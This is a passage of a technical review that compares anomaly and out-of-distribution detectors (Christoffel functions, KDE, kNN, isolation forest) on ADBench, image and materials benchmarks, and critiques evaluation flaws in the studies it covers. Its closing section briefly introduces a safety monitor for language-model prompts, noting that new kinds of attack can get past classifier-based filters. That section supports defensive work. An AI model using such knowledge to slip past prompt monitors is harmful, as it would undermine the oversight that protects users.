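The two are equal for the reading of 4 because the training readings are symmetric around 4. The best polynomial is therefore also symmetric, so it depends only on the squared distance from 4.

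The inequality proves half of the contrast between inside and outside. At an interior point of the support, Q_2d grows no faster than a polynomial in d, under the same conditions on the density as before, so U_d doesn't either. For a point outside, the earlier proof of exponential growth already used a polynomial in the squared distance, (1 − t/b)^d, which the univariate problem also allows. With a and b again the smallest and largest squared distances from x to the support, it gives

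$$U_d(x)\;\ge\;\Bigl(1-\frac{a}{b}\Bigr)^{-2d}$$

This bound grows exponentially with d, but the growth can be slow. For the pump's true support and a reading of 4, we have a = 4 and b = 36, so the guaranteed score is only 6.6 at d = 8.

Grivet and colleagues estimate the density by evaluating the one-variable Christoffel function at a small positive t. The detection score uses the function's value at zero, so it is not a density estimate.

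The univariate method needs no fitting, but unlike the original Christoffel function, it has to keep all the training points. The distances change with every input, so the detector computes n new distances for each query, as a KDE does. With n = 100,000 and p = 50, this takes about five million multiplications per query, while inverting a nine-row matrix takes fewer than a thousand. Like a KDE, the method also depends on the relative units of the variables.

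Grivet and colleagues timed their method on the 47 data sets of ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection problems, limiting each run to two hours and 16 GB. The table gives the average time per query in milliseconds. An asterisk marks methods that failed on some data sets in a group, and Grivet and colleagues warn that those averages may not be representative. Data sets in the first three groups have at most 50 dimensions.

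| Method | n up to 1,000 | n from 1,000 to 10,000 | n above 10,000 | p above 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 0.08 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 6.3* | 3.3* |
| kNN distance | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Univariate Christoffel | 21.0 | 3.8 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Full Christoffel | 57.5* | 9.2* | 2.9* | 78.8* | 25.8* |
| Kernelised Christoffel, Gaussian kernel | 13.8 | 3.2 | 1.9* | 3.3* | 6.7* |

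On average, the univariate method took about 11 milliseconds per query, compared with about 3 for KDE and kNN. These averages give a lot of weight to small data sets, where most of the time is probably fixed start-up time spread over a few test inputs. On data sets with more than 10,000 points, the univariate method and KDE took about the same time, as expected if both spend most of it computing distances. The kNN distance was about 30 times faster there, probably because its software can skip most of the training points. The full Christoffel function averaged 2.9 milliseconds on the large data sets it could handle, less than a quarter of the time for the univariate version.

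## Direct comparisons on tables of numbers

The most direct evidence of how well detectors find anomalies comes from tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a network connection, and each column is a measurement. Each row is also labeled as ordinary or anomalous, so the detectors' scores can be graded against the labels.

### Early comparisons

In 2017, Lasserre and Pauwels compared the Christoffel score with a KDE and a one-class SVM on 5,858 network connections, each described by three numbers. Attacks made up 1.6% of the connections. They published the area under the precision-recall curve for every setting they tried. The Christoffel score reached 0.08 at degree 1 and 0.18 at degrees 2 and 3, then fell to 0.13 at degree 6. Degree 1 ranks inputs exactly as the older Mahalanobis distance does, so degrees 2 and 3 more than doubled that baseline's result. The KDE reached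 0.13 at its best bandwidths and 0.04 at the widest. The one-class SVM reached 0.19, but at only one of 60 combinations of its two parameters.

A year later, Askari and colleagues tested their kernelised Christoffel function on 15 data sets, using the same measure. It had the best average, 0.522, but only when they scored all the rows, kept the 60% with the lowest scores, and refitted the detector on those. Without this filter, the average was 0.511, below the 0.514 for kNN with k = 5. They also tried filtering with kNN, which made it worse.

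Nearly all of the filter's benefit came from one data set, Annthyroid, where it raised the score from 0.191 to 0.355. On the other 14 data sets, the filtered version, the unfiltered version and kNN all averaged 0.53. On the eight data sets where the ordinary Christoffel function could run without exhausting memory, it averaged 0.49 and the unfiltered kernelised version averaged 0.48, so the kernel mainly helped by allowing the method to run on wider tables.

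The settings mattered far more than the choice of method. In one data set of handwritten digits, a third of the rows were outliers, so guessing would score about 0.33, but every method that ran scored between 0.21 and 0.24. With a much narrower Gaussian kernel and a larger ρ, the filtered version scored 0.979. Askari and colleagues say that tuning this version separately for each data set raised its average above 0.65, a much larger gain than any difference between the methods in their main comparison.

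In 2020, Vu and colleagues tested how sensitive detectors were to their settings, using a table of 3,772 thyroid patients with six measurements each. They treated the 93 patients with overactive thyroids as outliers. They trained each detector on normal cases only, then tested it on an equal mix of normal cases and outliers, flagging the half with the highest scores. Over 10 random splits, the Christoffel function compared well with KDEs that used Gaussian or Laplace kernels, and its results varied less with its degree than the KDEs' results did with their bandwidth.

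How stable a method looks depends on the range of settings tried. The Christoffel degree is a small whole number, while a bandwidth can vary by a factor of a hundred. In the network test, raising the degree from 1 to 2 more than doubled the Christoffel result. The thyroid test was easier than real screening because outliers made up half the test cases but only 2.5% of the original table.

The standard Christoffel detector in more recent tests is DyCF, which updates its inverse moment matrix as new points arrive. *Leveraging the Christoffel Function for Outlier Detection in Data Streams* (2025) compared DyCF with tuned rivals on synthetic and industrial data and found that it used less time and memory. A second version, DyCG, scores an input by how fast its Christoffel score grows with the polynomial degree. DyCG performed less well but needed no tuning.

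### The ADBench comparison

The largest comparison comes from the June 2026 runs on ADBench that Grivet and colleagues also timed. The 47 data sets range from 80 to 619,326 rows and from 3 to 1,555 columns. The 14 baselines were 10 established detectors and 4 other Christoffel methods. In each run, the researchers trained on a random 70% of the rows and tested on the other 30%, with the same share of anomalies in both parts. They repeated this five times, under the limits on time and memory described earlier.

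The univariate Christoffel function had the highest mean AP, 0.414. Isolation forest, the detector based on random splits, came second with 0.386. Guessing would average about 0.12, the mean share of anomalies in the 47 data sets. The table shows mean AP by group. The first three groups contain only data sets with at most 50 columns. An asterisk means the method failed on at least one data set in the group.

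| Method | n up to 1,000 (12 sets) | n from 1,000 to 10,000 (15 sets) | n above 10,000 (11 sets) | p above 50 (9 sets) | All 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate Christoffel | 0.527 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.361 | 0.414 |
| Isolation forest | 0.537 | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.302 | 0.386 |
| One-class SVM | 0.493 | 0.352 | 0.224 | 0.331* | 0.354* |
| Kernelised Christoffel, Gaussian kernel | 0.528 | 0.337 | 0.122* | 0.289* | 0.326* |
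| kNN distance | 0.507 | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.238 | 0.319 |
| KDE | 0.454 | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.155* | 0.295* |
| Full Christoffel (DyCF) | 0.349* | 0.275* | 0.309* | 0.049* | 0.259* |

The univariate method ranked fourth on the small data sets, only 0.01 behind first-placed isolation forest, and ranked first in the other three groups. Its advantage over kNN and KDE was largest on the data sets with many rows or many columns. Two simple detectors, one based on histograms of single columns and one on clusters, also averaged 0.36, well ahead of kNN and KDE.

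### Degrees chosen with the test labels

Grivet and colleagues ran the univariate method at every degree from 2 to 8 and reported the degree with the highest AP on each data set. AP depends on the anomaly labels, so this choice used information a real user wouldn't have. They chose DyCF's degree the same way, among the degrees at which it could run. They ran each of the ten established detectors only once, with the default settings of the Python library PyOD, which are k = 5 for kNN and a bandwidth of 1 for KDE.

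Taking the best of seven results raises an average even if all seven settings are equally good. Suppose the AP at the seven degrees varies independently around a common value on each data set, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the seven will then be about 0.027 above that value on average, which is close to the univariate method's lead of 0.028 over isolation forest. Grivet and colleagues say their method needs no parameter tuning, but testing that claim would require fixing one degree in advance for all 47 data sets.

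The 0.119 gap to KDE is harder to explain by this selection alone, but a bandwidth of 1 can't suit every data set. The researchers scaled each column to unit variance before running the baselines, so with p independent columns, two rows are typically about √(2p) apart. That is 2.4 bandwidths with three columns and 28 with 400. The same default therefore gives a fairly smooth density on a narrow table and something close to a nearest-neighbour distance on a wide one.

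The researchers also scaled the columns differently for the Christoffel methods, scaling each one to run from −1 to 1. The univariate score and the kNN distance both depend on the relative scale of the columns, so some of the difference between them may come from the scaling.

### Failed runs counted as zero

Failed runs appear to count as zero in all the averages. DyCG has a mean AP of 0.000 and no listed running time on the nine data sets with more than 50 columns, but AP can't be exactly zero if a test set contains at least one anomaly, because the precision at that anomaly's position is positive. DyCG's overall mean of 0.052 is also the average over all 47 data sets only if those nine count as zero. Leaving them out would give 0.064.

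This affects the full Christoffel method most. On six of the 12 small data sets, the moment matrix has more rows than there are training points even at degree 2, so it has no inverse. The hepatitis data set, for example, has 56 training points for a matrix with 210 rows. The overall figure of 0.259 therefore reflects both the method's accuracy and how often it could run. On the 11 data sets with more than 10,000 rows, the method averaged 0.309 despite some failures, nearly as high as isolation forest and well above kNN and KDE.

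KDE failed only on data sets with more than 50 columns. On the other 38 data sets, none of the five methods below failed. Their averages there are 0.426 for the univariate method, 0.405 for isolation forest, 0.359 for the one-class SVM, 0.338 for kNN and 0.328 for KDE. The order is the same as before, so failures don't explain why KDE did badly.

### Anomalies in the training data

The training rows contained the same share of anomalies as the test rows. This is realistic for cleaning a data set, but it particularly hurts kNN with a small k. The skin data set, for example, has 245,057 rows and only three columns, and its training part contains about 35,600 anomalies. A test anomaly there is likely to have five other anomalies close by, which makes it look normal to kNN at k = 5. A larger k would help if the anomalies formed small groups. Sun and colleagues also found that the best k rose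 with the size of the training set, even with clean data. These effects may explain why kNN nearly matched the univariate method on small data sets but had only about half its AP on large ones.

Grouping the data sets by their share of anomalies shows a similar contrast.

| Method | Under 3% anomalies (14 sets) | Over 25% anomalies (8 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate Christoffel | 0.313 | 0.651 |
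| Isolation forest | 0.286 | 0.596 |
| kNN distance | 0.180 | 0.618 |
| KDE | 0.134 | 0.620 |
| Guessing | 0.02 | 0.35 |

KDE and kNN beat isolation forest on data sets where anomalies were common, but fell far behind it where they were rare. Every method's AP rose with the share of anomalies, which is expected because AP rises with that share even for guessing, as the last row shows. The rise nonetheless surprised Grivet and colleagues, who suggested that some labels might be inconsistent. Relative to guessing, the detectors did much better on the data sets with rare anomalies than on those with common ones.

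### The spread across data sets

The univariate method's AP has a standard deviation of 0.288 across the data sets, about ten times its mean lead of 0.028 over isolation forest. Most of this spread reflects how hard each data set is, which affects both methods, so the lead should instead be compared with the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods on the same data set. With 47 data sets, the lead over isolation forest is at least twice its standard error only if that standard deviation is below about 0.10. For the mean lead of 0.119 over KDE, the limit is about 0.41, and the standard deviation is below that unless the univariate method tends to do well where KDE does badly. The choice of data sets in ADBench could therefore explain the lead over isolation forest, but is unlikely to explain the lead over KDE.

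Results on the smallest data sets are also noisy. Lymphography has six anomalies among 148 rows, so each test part contains about two. Moving one anomaly from first to third place in the ranking can change the AP by a third or more.

### CLOE and clean training data

Billet and colleagues tested CLOE, which computes a Christoffel score on eight numbers from an autoencoder, on 15 of the ADBench data sets. They trained every method on ordinary rows only and repeated each experiment five times. They chose CLOE's degree based on its loss on held-out ordinary rows, without anomaly labels, and ran the other methods with the settings from their original papers.

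| Method | Mean AP | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLOE | 0.590 | 0.871 |
| KDE | 0.569 | 0.857 |
| kNN distance | 0.510 | 0.815 |
| One-class SVM | 0.387 | 0.753 |
| Isolation forest | 0.363 | 0.734 |

KDE was close behind CLOE and far ahead of isolation forest, the reverse of its position in the June study. CLOE and KDE each had the higher AP on seven data sets, and they tied on one. CLOE's lead in the average depends on the backdoor data set, where it scored 0.745 and KDE scored 0.411. Without it, KDE would be ahead by 0.581 to 0.579.

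Billet and colleagues also replaced the Christoffel function with a KDE inside the same autoencoder, and the mean AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.676. On five data sets, however, the KDE version had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, the value produced when every input gets the same score. These look like numerical failures rather than evidence about density estimates. On the other ten data sets, the Christoffel version (CLOE) still did better, but by a smaller margin, with an average of 0.877 compared with 0.764 for the KDE version.

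Those five failures also make it unclear whether the test sets were built as described. Billet and colleagues describe training on 70% of the ordinary rows, validating on 20% and testing on 10%, with anomalies only in the test set. On the census data set, a test set with all the anomalies and a tenth of the ordinary rows would be about 40% anomalies. When every input has the same score, the AP equals the share of anomalies in the test set. The KDE version's AP on census was 0.062, the share of anomalies in the whole data set.

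Either the researchers tested on only a small fraction of the anomalies, or the test also included ordinary rows from the training data. The second would inflate the results, especially for KDE, which centres a kernel on each training row and so raises the estimated density there. It would explain why standard KDE had an AUROC of 0.881 on speech, a data set with 400 columns, when kNN had 0.501 and isolation forest 0.479. CLOE had 0.859 there, so it may have benefited too.

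Billet and colleagues evaluated CLOE's threshold, the highest training score, by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Its average F1 was 0.513, compared with 0.580 for the best threshold they could find using the labels and 0.243 for the highest validation score. If the tests did include training rows, CLOE's threshold had an unfair advantage because it can never flag them.

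### KDE and isolation forest in reverse order

Two other studies from autumn 2026 ran KDE and isolation forest on all 47 data sets and ranked them in opposite orders. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.762 for isolation forest, 0.729 for kNN and 0.708 for KDE. In *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (2026), KDE is the best of the classical detectors at 0.845, and isolation forest scores 0.048 lower. Neither study includes a Christoffel method.

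The most likely reason for the reversal is the difference in training data. KDE did worse than isolation forest in the June study, where the training data included anomalies as well as ordinary rows, but better in the CLOE study, where it included only ordinary rows. Kim and Scott's tests also showed that standard KDE performs worse when many of its training points are anomalies. A ranking from one kind of training data may therefore not hold for the other.

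The bandwidth probably matters as well. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, KDE had the highest AUROC on six data sets and kNN on two, but KDE's average was lower. A fixed bandwidth that suits some data sets and not others would produce this pattern.

### What a fair rerun would need

A fair rerun would try the same number of settings for each method, such as seven degrees, seven values of k and seven bandwidths. Large comparisons of this kind are feasible. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) compares 18 detectors on almost 1,000 data sets, with k tuned between 1 and 100 for kNN and similar methods. Two of the detectors also have a kernel bandwidth, but the paper kept the multiplier that controls it at 1.

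The analyst must choose the setting without using the labels that are used to grade the result. Holding back labelled anomalies from each data set isn't practical, because some contain only six. Instead, the analyst could choose the setting for each data set that has the highest average AP on the other 46. *Automated Machine Learning for Unsupervised Tabular Tasks* (2025) uses ADBench to compare LOTUS and MetaOD, two systems that select a detector automatically, and gives both the same options. Its baselines include kNN but neither KDE nor a Christoffel method.

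All methods that use distances should also receive the same scaled data. The analyst would run every method twice, once with anomalies in the training data and once without, and keep all training rows out of the test. The analyst would report failures as a separate count and take averages only over the data sets where every method finished. Publishing the paired differences for each data set would let readers check whether a lead comes from many data sets or from one, as with Annthyroid and backdoor.

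## Tests on the features of neural networks

People choose the columns of a data table because those measurements matter, whereas a photograph is a list of pixel brightnesses. A density score on pixels responds largely to properties such as overall brightness and background, and can fail badly as a result. Glow, for example, assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

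A trained classifier turns each input into a shorter list of numbers, called features, that helps it tell its classes apart. The networks that Sun and colleagues used have 512 features for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet. The classifier computes these features for every input anyway, so a detector can use them with little extra computation.

Early feature-based detectors fitted a Gaussian to each class and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class with a standard normality test and rejected normality at the 5% level. They used this result to argue for the kNN distance, which doesn't assume a particular distribution.

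### Deep nearest neighbours

In this method, often called deep kNN, the analyst runs every training image through the classifier, takes the features from just before the layer that produces the class scores, scales each vector to length one and stores it. The analyst computes a new image's vector the same way, and the image's score is the distance from that vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. The analyst sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

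Sun and colleagues tested this in 2022 with k = 50, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR95 in the first of the two senses), so lower is better.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | kNN | Mahalanobis, contrastive | kNN, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.24 | 27.97 | 1.51 | 2.42 |
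| LSUN (scenes) | 67.73 | 18.50 | 6.09 | 1.78 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.02 | 24.68 | 33.60 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 | 12.98 | 8.09 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.50 | 47.84 | 28.41 | 23.02 |
| Average | 37.94 | 29.15 | 16.52 | 11.07 |

On the ordinary network, kNN did better on average than the Mahalanobis distance but worse on three of the five sets. Its lead came from LSUN and Places365, where the Mahalanobis distance performed very poorly.

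The last two columns come from a network trained contrastively, which pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Both detectors improved a lot, and kNN now did better on four of the five sets. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes over the data and the ordinary one for 100.

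Other detectors did much worse on the same contrastive features. The local outlier factor accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, the one-class SVM 52% and isolation forest 65%. Isolation forest had beaten kNN on ADBench when the training rows contained anomalies, but here the training data was clean.

Detection was harder on ImageNet. With contrastive training and k = 1,000, kNN accepted 38.47% of unfamiliar images, compared with 63.24% for the Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mahalanobis distance's Gaussian assumption, which becomes less plausible with 1,000 varied classes. On an ordinary ImageNet network, kNN accepted 54.68% and the Mahalanobis distance 87.43%. ODIN, a detector that uses the classifier's confidence, accepted 56.48% on that network, only slightly more than kNN, and had a slightly higher AUROC than kNN. The large lead on ImageNet therefore depended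 on contrastive features as well as the kNN score.

Classifying an image took about 7 milliseconds, and searching the whole training set added about 3.4 milliseconds. Searching a random 1% of the set added no measurable time and raised the share of accepted images only to 39.18%.

### Why the scaling matters

On the contrastive ImageNet network, the detector did worse than chance without the scaling to length one. Sun and colleagues report that leaving out the scaling raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted by 61 percentage points, which means that the unscaled version accepted about 99% of them. A detector with random scores would have accepted 95%.

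Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose a training image has a vector of length 12. A new familiar image has a vector of length 24 that points only 10 degrees away, while an unfamiliar image has one of length 5 that points 60 degrees away. The distance to the training vector is 12.4 for the familiar image and 10.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image is closer. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 changes these distances to 0.17 and 1, which makes the familiar image closer.

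This may also be part of the reason why KDE did so badly on the unscaled features in Järve and colleagues' tests.

### Near and far inputs

All five of those CIFAR-10 test sets contain pictures that look quite unlike CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, separates such "far-OOD" tests from harder "near-OOD" ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet and show other single objects, such as bottles or apples. The far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

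ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues could not find a clear way to separate near sets from far ones by content. They instead called a set near if detectors did badly on it. Near sets are therefore harder on ImageNet by definition, but the ranking of detectors within each group is still informative.

The table gives AUROC, with kNN's rank among the methods that work on an already trained network.

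| Familiar data | kNN, near | kNN, far | Mahalanobis, near | Mahalanobis, far | Softmax confidence, near | Softmax confidence, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 (1st of 20) | 0.930 (2nd) | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.816 (9th of 20) | 0.932 (2nd) | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.711 (15th of 19) | 0.902 (7th) | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.852 |

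kNN beat the Mahalanobis distance everywhere, by wide margins on ImageNet. It also beat plain softmax confidence on far images. On near images it fell behind confidence as the number of classes grew, and on the full ImageNet most methods were better. The best there was ASH, which alters the activations in a late layer before the network computes its class scores, with 0.782 on near images and 0.957 on far ones.

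Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a separate set of unfamiliar images. A user who has no such images might get worse results than these.

### Attempts to improve kNN

In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the near-OOD problem to the stored training vectors. Some training images have extreme values on some features. On those features, these images are closer to near-OOD inputs than to typical familiar inputs, so the near-OOD inputs look familiar.

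Their fix is to limit how far each stored feature value can lie from the mean. They set the limit for each feature at a chosen percentile of the training values, then move every stored value beyond it back to the limit and leave new inputs unchanged. On ImageNet, this cut the share of near-OOD images that kNN accepted by 5.65 percentage points and did not worsen results on far ones. However, their near set is iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs that Zhang and colleagues class as far, so the result is weak evidence of how the fix would perform on the harder sets on which kNN came 15th.

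The best recent results on these image sets come from detectors that start from the classifier's output. Each feature in a typical image network is the average of a small grid of values that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) takes a statistic of each grid, such as its maximum, caps it, and adds up the results. It then multiplies another detector's score by this total.

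This method accepted 17.02% of unfamiliar images on ImageNet when combined with a score computed from the class outputs and a cap on unusually large features. The best kNN figure from 2022, with the same kind of cap, was 26.45%. The test images are presumably the same, since ODIN has identical averages in both papers, but the networks were trained differently.

Hassan and colleagues also multiply the kNN score by their total and report a considerable gain. This makes sense because the version based on channel averages roughly measures the length of the feature vector, which scaling to length one removes. In the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, though, their method was only slightly better than its closest rival.

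Detectors may rank differently on different networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detectors, including kNN, on 56 networks that share an architecture but were trained differently. As classifier accuracy increased, the detectors' average performance rose and then fell, though the pattern varied between detectors.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

A dog classifier should recognise a dog in a blurred photograph, even though the input is unusual. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of their ImageNet tests in which corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as in-distribution. Every method they tried performed very poorly on this version.

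In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested deep kNN on networks trained to recognise ten kinds of vehicle in simulated radar images. They had added so much noise to the training images that a person would find them hard to read, which helped the networks handle real radar images later. They set the kNN threshold to flag 1% of the noisy images, then tested four of the networks on other data.

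With k = 1, the detector flagged all photographs of household objects and all images of pure noise. It also flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated radar images without the added noise, although the networks still classified these images accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken from similar angles, although the networks made more mistakes on them. On real images from a steeper angle, the network for which the detector flagged the most images was also the most accurate of the four.

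The detector correctly flagged clean images as unlike the training data, but an operator who discarded every flagged image would have lost many of the easiest cases.

### Materials and a simulated lander

Most evidence on feature detectors comes from image classifiers. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a materials science benchmark, tested 15 detectors on networks that predict a numerical property of a crystal, such as its stiffness or refractive index. It held out one group of materials at a time, for example all carbides or all cubic crystals. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of splitting the materials gave 264 usable settings.

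All 15 detectors performed close to guessing.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training point | 0.531 | 1 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 2 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.520 | 3 |
| KDE | 0.518 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.513 | 6 |
| kNN distance, k = 20 | 0.512 | 7 (tied) |
| One-class SVM | 0.496 | 15 |

A normalizing flow is the same type of generative model as Glow. The best-performing method is a nearest-neighbour detector. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this method ranks inputs exactly as kNN on scaled features does with k = 1. The differences between the density scores are too small to matter in practice.

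Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and held-out materials to find out whether the detectors or the features were at fault. No real detector could use such labels, so if even this classifier fails, the features probably lack the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

Its AUROC was about 0.50 for three of the five properties. For the other two, refractive index and shear modulus, it averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings, while the cosine detector usually stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so the network has to keep that information. It may be able to predict other properties from coarser quantities such as density and average bond stiffness.

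In 111 of the 264 settings, the network predicted the held-out materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. A user who only wants to know when to distrust a prediction would have little reason to flag the held-out materials in those settings. In the other 153, the detectors performed better when the error rose more. For the cosine detector, a doubling of the error was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher.

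Density scores rank higher in *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), which tests them on raw inputs instead of network features. The state of its simulated lunar lander is only eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. KDE came third of eight detectors with a mean AUROC of 0.730, behind a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action (0.874) and a detector that uses statistics over a sliding window of time (0.839).

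KDE was the best detector for two of the nine anomalies, one that shifts all the readings to a new range (0.997) and one that makes the engine controls stick (0.919). It cannot detect a delay in the readings, because each delayed reading is ordinary and only its timing is wrong. The two detectors that did better on average both use the order of events, which the density of a single state does not capture.

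At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous moments, KDE also flagged 61% of normal moments, while the prediction model flagged 38%. But with the thresholds that the benchmark sets from normal runs, KDE raised its first alarm sooner, after an average of 163 steps compared with 272 for the prediction model.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the network may confidently call it a cat or a dog, although the picture looks like neither. Training did not reward the network for representing what makes an aeroplane different.

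They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Because cats were the only animals in the training data, the network could recognise them without learning how they differ from dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The overlap would also affect a kNN distance, because any detector that uses only the features gives the same score to two images with identical features.

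Li and colleagues find a second problem, which occurs even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Only a few directions in feature space may separate the two, but the Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction. When they used labelled unfamiliar images to choose how many of the main directions to keep, the distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best number for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an analyst can't choose it in advance.

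They also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the data. The model fitted the familiar data less and less well, but detection improved at every step.

The overlap shrinks slowly as networks get larger. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from across the internet, a linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard ImageNet test. A curved boundary might separate points that a flat one can't, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call this error irreducible for any feature-based detector. In the materials tests, however, a small neural network with the same labels did no better than the linear classifier.

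*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a related argument about classifiers whose training images are all of one kind. If every image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to diagnose disease, and the paper proves that an ideally compressed representation would discard this information completely. Real networks only approximate that ideal, but the retinal grading program in the first section could have a similar problem. A chest X-ray should be an easy far-OOD case, yet the program's features may not record that it isn't a retina.

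### Replies to the objection

One option is to change the features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a broadly trained "teacher" network to guide the training of a classifier on images of one kind, and reports better detection with most scores. Using the teacher's features directly with the Mahalanobis distance gave an error rate of 1.09% at the 95% threshold on images of a different kind. On new classes of the same kind, the error rate was 81.21%, compared with 95% for guessing. Contrastive training lowered kNN's error rate on such classes from 70.28% to 64.68%. The paper describes this near-OOD problem as largely unsolved.

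One can also train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, accepts the objection but shows that some failures come from the test. In one benchmark of scanned documents, detectors had to flag memos, but the network had trained on memos and the stored familiar data also contained them. kNN's AUROC was 0.634, and it rose to 0.924 after Balachandran retrained the network without memos. For three other document classes held out in the same way, the AUROC was between 0.849 and 0.902.

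This mistake probably doesn't explain the weak near-OOD results on standard image sets. Balachandran devised a check for it and ran it on 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which are simply hard to tell apart.

The document results count against the strongest form of the objection. Those classifiers were never trained on the held-out classes, and kNN still detected them well. But they started from a model with broad earlier training, whereas the network that confused dogs with cats had been trained on only three classes. Li and colleagues concede that broad pre-training generally helps. How much a classifier's features leave out seems to depend heavily on what the network was trained on before and alongside its task.

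### The missing polynomial detectors

Deep kNN's original comparison, OpenOOD v1.5, *MOOD* and *OOD-RL-Bench* all omit the Christoffel function and other SOS estimators. For image networks, the number of features is enough to explain the omission. The ImageNet network has 2,048 features, so the moment matrix at degree 2 would have 2.1 million rows. That is more than the number of training images, so the matrix would have no inverse. As noted earlier, scaling the vectors to length one also leaves the matrix without an inverse.

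Dimension doesn't explain why the other two benchmarks left out polynomial methods. Two of the four materials networks have only 64 features, which gives a matrix with 2,145 rows at degree 2, and the lander's eight numbers give one with 495 rows at degree 4. An ordinary laptop can invert either matrix. A simpler explanation may be that most of the detectors in *MOOD* come from earlier work on images and anomaly detection, where polynomial methods are rare. The univariate Christoffel function needs no large matrix and could run on 512 features with about as much computation as a KDE, but it dates only from June 2026.

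A test on compressed features would fill the gap for image networks. An analyst could scale the CIFAR-10 features to length one and then keep the 16 directions in which the familiar images vary most. At degree 4, the moment matrix would have 4,845 rows, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. The compressed vectors would also no longer lie on the surface of a sphere, which would remove that obstacle to inverting the matrix.

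The analyst would then run kNN, KDE and the Christoffel score on the same 16 numbers, and kNN on all 512 features. Comparing the two kNN results would show how much detection performance the compression loses, and comparing the Christoffel score with kNN on the 16 numbers would show the effect of the detector alone. The Christoffel score at degree 1 is equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance, so any gain at higher degrees would come from the more complicated boundary.

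The test would need to report results for near and far images separately, because compression could affect them differently. The directions in which familiar images vary most aren't necessarily those that best distinguish unfamiliar images. ViM gets part of its score from the directions that compression discards, and in OpenOOD v1.5 it did best on far images for CIFAR-10 among the methods that work on an already trained network. A fair test would therefore also use the amount that compression removes from each feature vector as a second score.

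## Monitors for language models and industrial equipment

A monitor has to score inputs as they arrive, and a person or a program has to act on the result, whereas researchers running a benchmark score a fixed collection of inputs and study the results afterwards. Two detectors from 2026 were built as monitors. One combines balls and density estimates to check prompts to language models, and the other uses the Christoffel function to check circuit boards on a production line.

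Many safety filters for language models are classifiers trained on harmful text, so a new kind of attack may get past them. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector, T3, on safe prompts alone and flags anything unlike them. The safe set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions to AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly.

### Four counts for each prompt

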